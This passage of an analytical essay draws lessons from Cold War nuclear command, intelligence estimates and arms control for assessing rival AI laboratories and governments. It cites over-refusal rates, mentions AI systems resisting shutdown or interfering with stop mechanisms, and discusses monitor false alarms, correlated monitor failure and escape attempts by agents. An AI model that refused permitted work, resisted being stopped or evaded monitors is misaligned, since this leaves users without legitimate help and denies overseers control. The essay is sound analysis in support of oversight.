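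Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, edited *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987) with Steinbruner and Charles Zraket. He emphasised how hard it was to predict what a damaged command system could still do. Neither an attacker nor a defender could be sure whether the system would keep working after a strike. That uncertainty might discourage a calculated attack but would still push a frightened leader to act early.

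American submarines weaken the argument somewhat. Their crews could fire without a code from Washington, so a Soviet attacker who destroyed the command there still had to expect retaliation. But without that command, nobody could have called off the retaliation or agreed to a ceasefire.

The evidence for the argument is better on the Soviet side. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began an extensive programme to make launch on warning possible, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that a strike on warning or after an attack became its main plan. American officials kept launch on warning as an option without formally committing to it. Blair thought their command system was so weak that they had little alternative in practice, and Wainstein and colleagues had already described much the same weakness in a secret study.

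### Perimeter

Soviet planners also prepared to retaliate even if an attack killed their leaders. A surviving command centre could launch missiles with its own codes, but only if the supreme commander had given permission beforehand, the centre had lost contact with him, and sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

The Perimeter system was a backup way of sending the launch order. Its command rockets would fly over the missile bases and broadcast launch codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, even if every other link had failed.

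Western journalists have called Perimeter a doomsday machine. Its designers did plan an automatic mode. Once a leader had switched the system on, the command rockets would launch unless somebody cancelled them within a set time. Planners rejected this mode because they might have been unable to stop it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the version in service probably always needed a human order to launch. This is not certain, because the paper relies on a handful of open sources, including Blair and the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich.

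Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that others will retaliate after his death can wait to see whether an alarm is real. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could have done little to deter the United States. It probably served mainly to reassure Soviet commanders.

American policy gave Soviet leaders reason to worry. In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on attacking those leaders and their communications. The United States was planning to destroy Soviet commanders' means of controlling their weapons, even though it wanted them to stay firmly in control.

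### Helping a rival control its weapons

Locks were simpler, because a Soviet lock against unauthorized use put the United States at almost no disadvantage. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards, including the new locks, at an arms control conference in Michigan. Officials hoped that Soviet planners would learn of the idea and copy it. American scientists reportedly also raised it with Soviet colleagues at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. The Soviet Union did fit blocking devices to its weapons, but it is unclear how much American hints influenced that decision.

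Supporters of helping the Soviet Union thought that a rogue Soviet launch would endanger Americans whoever caused it. The United States could publish the general idea of a lock without revealing how to pick one. After 1991 it went much further and paid for secure containers, safer railway wagons and accident equipment for Russian warheads. None of this required either country to reveal a warhead design.

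The main worry about sharing details of American locks was that they might help someone defeat them. Better control could also encourage a rival to take more risks elsewhere, such as by spreading its weapons among more bases or keeping them readier to fire. If a lock reduces the risk from each weapon by 80 percent, the total risk still falls unless the rival deploys at least five times as many weapons. With numbers like these, the case for sharing is strong, but a lock that removed only a tenth of the risk could easily do more harm than good.

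A rival may also distrust help with securing its weapons. After 2001 the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, according to a 2007 report in the New York Times. American officials decided not to share the locks used on American weapons, though Agnew thought any new nuclear power should get help with locks. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

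### Judging a rival laboratory's controls

An assessor of AI rivalry has to judge whether a rival could contain a dangerous system, notice that something had gone wrong and stop it. General answers would be enough to compare laboratories, without passwords, network plans or other details that would help an intruder.

| Question about the laboratory | Nuclear counterpart | Evidence an outsider might get |
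|---|---|---|
| What can a system reach while it is training or taking a test? | Locks and guarded storage | Incident reports and outside evaluations |
| Who watches it, and could all the monitors fail together? | Satellites backed up by radars | Results of exercises |
| Who can stop a run, and can anyone overrule them to save time? | Authority to launch | Past cases in which staff stopped a run |
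| How long does it take to get from an alarm to a stop? | Warning time | Timelines of past incidents |

A written policy is weak evidence on any of these. A code of eight zeros, for example, would have satisfied a rule that every missile must have a code. Incident timelines are better evidence, because they can be compared. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a rival could check its record against that.

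The always/never dilemma also arises in everyday uses of AI, because a cautious system refuses some legitimate work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. On some tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more errors. A company that loses customers over refusals will be tempted to loosen its controls, much as SAC wanted nothing to delay a launch.

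Monitoring will also produce many false alarms. If a laboratory's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a real escape attempt happens once a month, they will see about 30,000 false alarms for each real one. NORAD's stages are a sensible way to handle them, with quick checks resolving most alarms and senior people reviewing the few that remain. Its use of both satellites and radars, which detect different things, is also worth copying, because two monitors running the same model may miss the same problem.

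AI operators have an important advantage over NORAD's officers, because engineers can usually restart a training run from a saved copy and lose only hours or days of work, whereas nobody can recall a missile. It is therefore reasonable for them to stop a run on weak evidence, while a president should demand very strong evidence before launching. The advantage disappears if a laboratory is racing so hard that its staff need senior approval for every pause, or if other people's services depend on the system. It also shrinks if the system can interfere with the means of stopping it.

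An assessor should also ask whether a laboratory has handed the decision to software. Automatic stopping is usually safe, for the reasons above, but automatic retaliation against a suspected cyberattack is much riskier because it could turn a false alarm into a real conflict before anyone checks the evidence. The Soviet planners who rejected Perimeter's automatic mode recognised the same danger.

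### What AI rivals can share

Better control in a rival laboratory helps everyone if that laboratory might otherwise lose control of its system. But a safety method that improves control can also save the rival time, and the leading laboratory may become less careful if it sees its lead shrinking. An assessor has to weigh that risk against the benefit of better control.

Suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and the follower a 40 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 52 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.6). The leader then shares a method that halves the follower's risk to 20 percent but also narrows the gap between them, and the leader responds by taking less care, which raises its own risk to 25 percent. The chance of at least one disaster falls to 40 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.8), so sharing was still worthwhile. If the leader's risk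 had risen above 40 percent, sharing would have increased the chance of a disaster.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the winner's system matters, so helping a team that was going to lose anyway would bring no benefit. That seems too pessimistic for the present, when several laboratories run powerful systems at once and any of them could have an accident.

Which methods a laboratory shares matters more than whether it shares in general. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint work might advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They thought the most suitable areas were ways of verifying claims about AI and shared protocols for working safely. They were more cautious about joint testing, because a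 test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build that ability or how far a rival has got.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, also considers what work competitors would want to share. It compares AI developers with aircraft makers, which compete for sales but exchange safety information. The comparison is encouraging but only partly fits. A crash damages confidence in flying generally, so every manufacturer gains by preventing the next one, and knowing why an engine failed rarely helps a rival build a faster aircraft. An AI developer's account of how its system escaped, however, might reveal a good deal about what the system could do.

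Reports of failures are still among the better things to share, if developers remove the technical detail. A rival can learn from such a report that agents in supposedly separate tests found a way to communicate, but not how the developer trained them. Procedures for stopping a run are also among the better things to share, since they describe who may act and how quickly. Training methods that make a system follow complicated instructions more reliably are among the worse, because they improve the product as well as its safety.

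OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models because they work under the same laws and neither had to reveal how it trained its own. An American and a Chinese laboratory would trust each other less, and either might suspect that the other's monitoring software was a way to spy. Pakistan's worry about American locks suggests that rivals should exchange published principles, which each can check and use to build its own tools, before they offer each other finished ones.

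## Checking how the rival sees the balance

Deterrence depends on what the other side's leaders expect to happen if they attack. Even if American analysts concluded that a Soviet first strike would fail, Soviet leaders could still order one if their own staff, using a different method, told them it would work. Andrew Marshall therefore wanted to know how the Soviets themselves assessed the balance.

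Marshall explained what it would take to see the balance as Soviet planners did in a 1982 article in the journal *Policy Sciences*. American analysts usually reran their own calculations with slightly different Soviet numbers, which he thought was not enough. He wanted them to imitate a Soviet assessment as closely as possible, using the wars that Soviet planners thought most likely and the outcomes they would use to judge success.

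### Reconstructing Soviet calculations

The Soviet Union kept its war plans secret, so American analysts relied on textbooks, articles in the General Staff's restricted journal *Military Thought*, and lucky finds. One such find, described in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), came from an Afghan colonel who attended the General Staff's academy from 1973 to 1975 and copied out its lectures, largely word for word. He gave them to the American government in 1981, after Soviet troops had invaded his country.

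In *A Peacetime/Wartime Framework*, Garrett and Glaser (1984) drew partly on interviews from the previous summer in Moscow and Beijing. They found that American studies of nuclear war concentrated on how it would start and how the missile exchanges would go, while Soviet and Chinese analysts cared more about how it would end. A Soviet planner might expect his country to survive a war with the United States but then lose a long struggle with China, whose less centralised economy would suffer less from the destruction. Garrett and Glaser thought the Soviet Union would have to hold back thousands of warheads for that struggle. An American who compared only the two superpowers' arsenals would have counted those warheads as a threat to the United States.

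This was still educated guesswork. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986), American intelligence agencies admitted they had no specific evidence of how Soviet leaders judged their chances in a global nuclear war. They suspected that the Soviet military rated some of its own forces lower, and thought its missile silos more vulnerable, than American analysts did.

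### Asking the planners

After the Cold War ended, Marshall's office could check how the Soviets had seen the balance. It paid a contractor, BDM, to interview former Soviet officers, missile designers, industrial managers and Communist Party officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports the results in two volumes. John Hines, who had spent years among government analysts in Washington, asked different people the same questions where he could and tried to interview each one alone. He interviewed the best-informed several times over three or four years. He also interviewed former American officials to compare what each side had believed. His doctoral thesis uses the same interviews.

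The interviews suggested that American analysts had understood the main points of Soviet doctrine but had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness more often than they had underrated it. Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war and did not expect to win one in any meaningful sense. But they sought superiority because they thought equality was unstable and would feel safe only if they were ahead. The American analysts who believed Moscow had settled for parity were therefore also wrong.

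Some of the worst misunderstandings arose because the two sides expected silos to be attacked in different ways. American analysts generally assumed that an attacker would explode warheads in the air above missile silos, while Soviet planners preferred to explode them on the ground. Each side seems to have assumed that the other shared its approach. Soviet planners calculated that ground bursts would destroy American silos so easily that they thought the United States must intend to fire its missiles first. American analysts, who assumed air bursts, thought Soviet silos were safer than Soviet planners did. So when Soviet engineers shortened launch times, American analysts saw preparations for a first strike, although the main purpose was to launch the missiles before an attack destroyed them.

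The two sides also defined a reliable missile differently. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on strategic weapons to the Party's Central Committee, told Hines that Soviet analysts gave their SS-19 missile an overall rating of 90 percent and the American Minuteman 70 to 80 percent. Yet in the late 1960s a Minuteman silo could withstand ten times as much pressure as a Soviet one. The Soviet rating also covered the control centres and communications that a missile would need to launch after an attack, and Soviet analysts thought the American ones were weak.

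Soviet leaders could misread even a message that reached them. In 1991 Marshall told Hines that Carter's Presidential Directive 59 was meant to show Soviet leaders that they would not escape destruction in a nuclear war. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown personally cleared articles about it so that they would understand this. Soviet leaders instead took the directive for a plan to kill them in a surprise first strike. It may have made war less attractive to them, but it also gave them a reason to fire early in a crisis.

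Meanwhile, American officials had come to think that the Soviet Union was unlikely to strike first if it expected an American attack. Burr and Savranskaya point out that Soviet planners had kept this option open and that the American war plan included a similar one. In a crisis, an American president who underestimated this danger might have ordered a precaution that set off a Soviet attack.

### Who decided how many missiles to build

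The most surprising finding was how much power the Soviet arms industry had. According to Hines, the ministries that made the weapons usually got their way. When Dmitrii Ustinov, who had overseen the arms industry for the Party, became defence minister in 1976, one general felt that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". American analysts had mostly assumed that Soviet generals ordered the weapons they wanted and factories supplied them, so they looked for a military purpose behind every new missile.

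Kataev remembered a factory director asking Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, the director asked how else he could feed his workers, and Ustinov took them. Kataev said the factories built up to eight full sets of some submarine missiles when one and a half would have been plenty.

In 1969 Soviet leaders had to choose between two new ICBMs, the SS-17 and the SS-19. Brezhnev asked Ustinov and a senior scientist, Mstislav Keldysh, to draft a decision, and they recommended building both. An official took the papers to defence minister Andrei Grechko's country house for his signature. Grechko disliked the plan, so he left by the back door and stayed away for several hours. An American analyst who later saw two similar missiles enter service would have had trouble guessing how the decision was made.

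In a September 1995 memorandum, Marshall wrote that he was not entirely satisfied with the report and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that Marshall doubted the industrialists had determined the size of Soviet forces. He did not object in principle to such explanations, since he had made a similar argument himself in 1972.

His doubt was reasonable. The generals had a motive to blame industry for an arsenal that had helped ruin the country. Kataev, one of the main witnesses, also helped arrange interviews and advised Hines on who had mattered in Soviet decisions. But people from both camps described industry as the stronger, and the industrialists gained little by admitting it.

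Testimony after the fact has other weaknesses. The interviewees had just lost the Cold War, and some wanted to look peaceful, or at least sensible. Many disliked tape recorders, so Hines and his colleagues wrote up some conversations from memory. They could seldom check what they heard against documents, because Soviet archives for the years after 1963 were practically closed. Kataev insisted that the American MX missile programme dated from about 1963, although it began in the 1970s. Witnesses also disagreed about whether the Perimeter system could launch missiles automatically.

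Some questions may never have had an answer. Kataev was certain that the Party had rejected limited nuclear strikes of any kind. Hines asked him what the leadership would have done if the United States had hit two or three remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause Kataev said, "I just don't know."

### Team B

Nobody could ask such questions in 1976, when officials in Washington were arguing bitterly over what the Soviet Union wanted. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews intelligence work, thought the CIA's yearly estimates understated the Soviet threat. The Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the same secret evidence. One panel looked at air defences, one at missile accuracy and one at Soviet strategic aims. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the third, which is the one usually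 called Team B. The organisers had picked people with a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat, so its members were not a neutral sample.

In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Pipes and his colleagues on Team B accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. They said the CIA supposed that Soviet leaders, like Americans, regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. They also thought the agency paid too much attention to what satellites could photograph and too little to what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. From those writings and the size of the Soviet build-up, Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

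Later official estimates adopted much of this language. It also became harder to defend a middle position. Hines recalled arguing in the early 1980s that Soviet officers did not treat nuclear weapons casually and were improving their conventional forces partly to avoid using nuclear weapons. Some officials took him to mean that the Soviet Union was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

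### The window of vulnerability

Fear of Soviet missiles grew into a specific scenario in which the Soviet Union would fire as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs and destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were not accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, so he could either attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next, or give in. People who believed this expected a "window of vulnerability" to open in the early 1980s and close later in the decade, when the United States would have new missiles. They worried less about the attack itself than about what Soviet leaders might demand if they thought it would work.

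Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these estimates with Soviet documents.

| | American estimate | Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (CEP) of the first Soviet ICBMs with independently aimed warheads | 470 metres, then about 400 after 1976 | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy (CEP) of the improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
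| Strength of the best-protected Soviet silos | 5,000 psi, in some estimates 15,000 or more | 1,500 psi |

The CIA's original estimate of 470 metres already overstated Soviet accuracy, and the revision after Team B overstated it further. These errors matter because a warhead with a CEP of 400 metres has only about two-fifths of the counter-military potential of one with a CEP of 250 metres. In 1981 American intelligence reported that two Soviet warheads aimed at a Minuteman silo had a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying it. The 1986 estimate was lower, at 65 to 75 percent, but still too high. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached the level reported in 1981 by 1991.

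Soviet silos were also much weaker than Americans believed. In 1979 about two-fifths of them could withstand no more than 150 psi. American intelligence had estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, while Podvig puts the number available for retaliation in 1979 at about 300. The supposed Soviet advantage after an exchange of strikes therefore rested on overestimates of both the damage a Soviet strike could do and the number of Soviet missiles that would survive an American one.

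The scenario had been doubtful even on the American figures. According to an official 1980 estimate, the rest of the American force could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missiles in the existing Minuteman silos, which the scenario had treated as highly vulnerable.

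Podvig goes further and argues that Soviet leaders were not trying to build a first-strike force. They spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and electronics that could survive radiation, all of which help a country to retaliate. They also cancelled a steerable warhead that would have been far more accurate. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a government may cancel a weapon that is too expensive or doesn't work. In 1983 the Soviet Union did begin developing missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, which it deployed in 1988.

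Podvig took his figures mainly from Kataev's private papers, so they are not fully independent of the BDM interviews. But Kataev could hardly have altered test-flight records to support an argument he would have with Americans fifteen years later. The documents are much stronger evidence of missile accuracy than anybody's memory.

### What Team B's defenders say

Team B's defenders can answer that the team never claimed to measure Soviet chances of success. Its members wrote that they were assessing what the Soviet Union was striving for, and a country with inaccurate missiles may still want accurate ones. The National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of Team B's report, argues that the CIA's estimates had drifted far from the actual Soviet programmes. It credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and other habits that still mislead American analysts.

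The interviews support some of this. Soviet leaders did want superiority, and they did not see preparing to fight a war as the opposite of deterring one. Team B was also right that American programmes did not explain the steady growth of the Soviet arsenal. However, it attributed that growth to a grand strategy, while Hines attributed it to factory managers protecting their production lines.

The Soviet Defence Ministry's 1968 study and nearly all the planners Hines met contradicted Team B's central claim. Team B had mistaken belligerent military writings and the views of men such as Grechko for the settled opinion of the whole leadership. It rightly warned against assuming that an opponent thinks like oneself, but then assumed that the opponent thought the opposite, which needed just as much evidence.

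### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing one, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, passed these instructions to the British.

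US-Soviet relations were dreadful by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and the United States was about to put new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

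American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed. In its report, which the government released in 2015, the board criticised the 1984 estimates as overconfident and found that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". The board thought Perroots had made the right choice, but largely by instinct.

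The board also described a KGB computer model that combined some 40,000 military, economic and political factors into one score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. No American office would have chosen to measure the balance this way. The KGB considered a score of 60 safe and thought that 40 would mean dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. American officials were then worried about a window of vulnerability that favoured the Soviet Union, so each side had calculations showing that it was in danger.

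Several historians doubt that Able Archer brought war close. Vojtech Mastny and Mark Kramer found little sign of panic among Soviet leaders. Simon Miles argued in a 2020 article, using Warsaw Pact archives, that Eastern intelligence services knew the exercise was routine and that RYaN was still taking shape in 1983.

The Soviet witnesses disagreed as well. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, one of the most senior officers on the General Staff in 1983, told Hines and colleagues that nobody had considered war imminent. He said Gordievsky had invented his story to impress the West, since the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB man. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev, remembered long hours and more tension than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

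Both men may have been telling the truth. Officers can be badly worried without expecting an attack that week, and Gordievsky did not need to know the General Staff's opinion to report what the KGB had ordered him to look for. There is fairly good evidence of a long period of real fear, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders nearly went to war over one exercise. The American estimate of 1984 was a mistake, even if its conclusion was roughly right, because the analysts were surer than their evidence allowed.

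### What Chinese and American officials say about AI

Anyone assessing the AI rivalry needs to know whether each government fears losing control of its own systems. Restraint is possible if both do, but if only one does, its restraint may let the other take the lead.

Chinese officials have addressed the danger fairly directly. In 2024 a government-supervised standards committee published a framework warning that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. The second edition, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In early 2025 the government added AI safety incidents to its national emergency plan. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and must be safe, reliable and controllable.

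The Chinese word for "controllable" can describe a machine that obeys its operators, but officials also use it for content that the Party can supervise and for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. An American who reads every use of the word as concern about runaway AI is mirror-imaging. China was also promoting AI heavily. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

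American officials put more stress on winning. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House acknowledged that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work and called for research on controlling them. But it presented the poor understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other dangerous work. In February 2026 Time reported that the United States had declined to back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which China supported. All of this came before the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, so an assessor should check whether either has changed its language since.

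Expert surveys are a poor substitute for knowing what officials think. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to resist being switched off. Many of these specialists were expressing concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it, and politicians can do the same.

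### Telling concern from bargaining

A government may talk about losing control of AI because it is frightened, or because it wants a rival to slow down or lift chip export restrictions. Its public statements are weak evidence of its motive, because it would make them in either case.

Suppose an assessor thinks a rival government is equally likely to be sincere or only bargaining. A sincere government has a 90 percent chance of publicly warning about loss of control, and a bargaining one has an 80 percent chance. Hearing the warning raises the estimated chance of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. Suppose also that a sincere government has a 30 percent chance of delaying one of its own leading systems on safety grounds, and a bargaining one has a 3 percent chance. Learning of such a delay raises the estimate from 50 to 91 percent. If no delay occurs, the estimate drops only to 42 percent,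 because most sincere governments wouldn't have ordered one either.

| Evidence | More likely if the concern is sincere | More likely if it is a bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Orders and plans for the government's own staff | Speeches at international meetings |
| Spending | Money and computing power for research on control | New committees with small budgets |
| Rules at home | Compulsory tests for loss of control before release | Tests mainly of what a chatbot may say |
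| Demands on others | Proposals that would also slow its own developers | Proposals that would slow only the rival |

By this standard the evidence on China is mixed. The emergency plan is a good sign, since the government wrote it mostly for its own officials. But the tests China has required before companies release chatbots to the public have dealt mainly with political and social content. The American record is also mixed. The White House has expressed little alarm in public, but there has been some support for research on control.

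An assessor also has to find out who decides. Team B read Soviet generals closely, but industrialists had more say over how many missiles the country built. A Chinese standards committee may have little influence over a company racing to release a model, and a worried official in Washington may have no power to delay an American release. Records of past disputes are better evidence than an organisation chart. They can show, for example, whether a safety office has ever stopped a release that a company or ministry wanted.

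A government can also fear a danger and use it to bargain. In 1983 Soviet leaders used the danger of war as propaganda against the new American missiles, and some of them were probably afraid as well. China can likewise demand access to chips and still be sincere in its warnings about AI, just as an American official can want to stay ahead and still be concerned.

One fairly easy check is to ask a rival's officials what they would do if one of their own laboratories could not shut down a system. Officials who have planned for this should be able to say who would take charge and whom they would call abroad. A vague answer is harder to interpret, because it may mean that their stated concern is insincere or that, like Kataev, they have never had to think the problem through.

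## Using assessments to negotiate limits

Enemies can bargain over weapons when both stand to gain. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin named three interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared: avoiding a war that neither intended, limiting the damage if war came anyway, and spending less on preparing for it. They used "arms control" for any military cooperation between enemies that served these ends, including unwritten understandings. Arms control differed from disarmament because a safer balance might require more of some weapons, such as missiles on submarines.

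### What satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Henry Kissinger ran the American preparations through a committee called the Verification Panel. For each type of weapon, the panel's staff asked how an agreement might limit it, how soon American intelligence would notice cheating, and what the United States could do in response. Kissinger called the results building blocks, because negotiators could combine them into different proposals.

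Analysts then simulated a nuclear exchange between the forces that each proposal would allow. They judged the outcome by four tests, which Rumsfeld repeated in a 1976 defence review (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*). The United States had to be certain it could retaliate. Its forces should not encourage a Soviet first strike. The Soviet Union should not be able to do much more damage to American cities and industry than it would suffer itself. The fourth test, which required a light missile defence for the whole country, lapsed in 1972 because the United States had signed a treaty that ruled out such a defence.

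Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let foreign inspectors near its missiles, so negotiators could limit only what satellites and distant radars could see. Satellites could photograph silos, which take many months to dig and cannot move, and the missile tubes of submarines, which spend a long time in the shipyard. They could not see spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The negotiators therefore set limits by counting launchers, although analysts knew that a launcher count was a poor measure of a force's strength.

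Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze ICBM launchers for five years at the number already built or under construction, which was 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to retire older launchers to reach its maximum. The agreement did not limit bombers, where the United States was ahead, or warheads. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

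The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions in private. Officials used it to discuss two complaints that would have been hard to settle in public. American officials asked about new Soviet silos that looked like extra launchers, and Soviet officials explained that they were for launch control. Soviet officials complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during building work, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

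The commission could not fix a badly written term. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators refused to define "heavy". The Americans issued their own definition. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light SS-11s with the much larger SS-19. Critics in Washington called this cheating, but the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition and was not bound by it.

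### The logic of the ABM Treaty

The other Moscow agreement limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. In June 1967, Robert McNamara had tried to interest the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in such a limit. Kosygin was indignant because he thought that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not.

McNamara's case against missile defence depended on how a rival would respond. Missile defences need huge radars that take years to build. A rival planner who sees the radars going up has to assume that interceptors will follow, so he orders more warheads to overwhelm them. The defender has then spent heavily and faces a larger attack. A partial defence could also make striking first more tempting, as Glenn Kent's calculations later showed.

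The ABM Treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. A hundred interceptors can stop at most a hundred warheads, so either side could be sure that several hundred surviving warheads were enough to retaliate. The treaty also restricted radars, which satellites can detect long before a defence is ready. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them little use for guiding interceptors to defend its interior.

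The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on large radars gave both sides years of warning, and they worked. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States had opened its permitted missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months because it offered so little protection. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

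### How multiple warheads escaped

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile attack several targets, which removed much of the value of limiting launchers. American officials had justified MIRVs mainly as a way to get past Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that justification, but the United States had already put MIRVs on missiles in service.

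In a hypothetical case, each side has 1,000 missiles in silos. Each attacking warhead has a 39 percent chance of destroying a silo, as in the earlier worked example, and the attacker sends two warheads to each silo if it has enough.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's warheads left | Defender's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 613 |
| 3 | 667 | 999 | 1,128 |
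| 10 | 200 | 8,000 | 3,760 |

All three cases have the same limit of 1,000 launchers. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker disarms itself, but if each carries ten, the attacker finishes ahead by more than two to one. An analyst who ran this simulation would have advised limiting warheads per missile before anything else.

The best time to stop MIRVs was before either side had finished testing them. Radars and ships can watch a missile test, so each country could have checked a ban on flight tests fairly well. Once a type of missile has been tested with multiple warheads, outsiders can't tell how many each missile carries. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. In April 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but the proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow was certain to refuse. The ban would also have stopped the Soviet Union from running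 tests the United States had already run. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. This would have let the Soviet Union catch up, and the United States could not have checked what Soviet factories were making. The first American MIRVs entered service in June 1970, and the Soviet Union began its own tests in 1973. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

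A disagreement over intelligence made restraint harder. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes the dispute over whether the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, carried MIRVs. The 1968 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, concluded that it did not, but the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed. In 1969 Nixon needed evidence of a serious threat to get his missile defence system, Safeguard, through Congress, and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird testified that the SS-9 had MIRVs or soon would. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused to endorse this claim. The 1969 estimate kept the original conclusion but weakened it, and dissenting agencies filled the footnotes with their objections. Laurence Lynn, a member of Kissinger's staff, called the text "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions".

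The SS-9 never carried independently aimed warheads, so Helms's analysts were right. But officials wanted to use the estimate for two conflicting purposes. Negotiators needed to know whether there was still time to ban such warheads, while a Secretary of Defense trying to win a vote was helped more by an estimate that the Soviets already had them.

### Agreements on accidents and misreading

Other agreements left the size of the forces alone and tried to prevent a war that began by mistake.

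| Agreement | What each side had to do |
|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Keep a direct line open and deliver messages promptly to the head of government |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Maintain safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use; report at once any unexplained nuclear incident, or any unidentified object on its warning systems, that could create a risk of nuclear war; announce missile tests that would cross its borders in the other's direction |
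| Incidents at sea (1972) | Keep ships and aircraft from harassing the other's, for instance by simulating attacks; warn of dangerous exercises; meet every year to review incidents |
| Nuclear risk reduction centers (1987) | Staff a centre in its capital to send and receive notices, beginning with missile launches |

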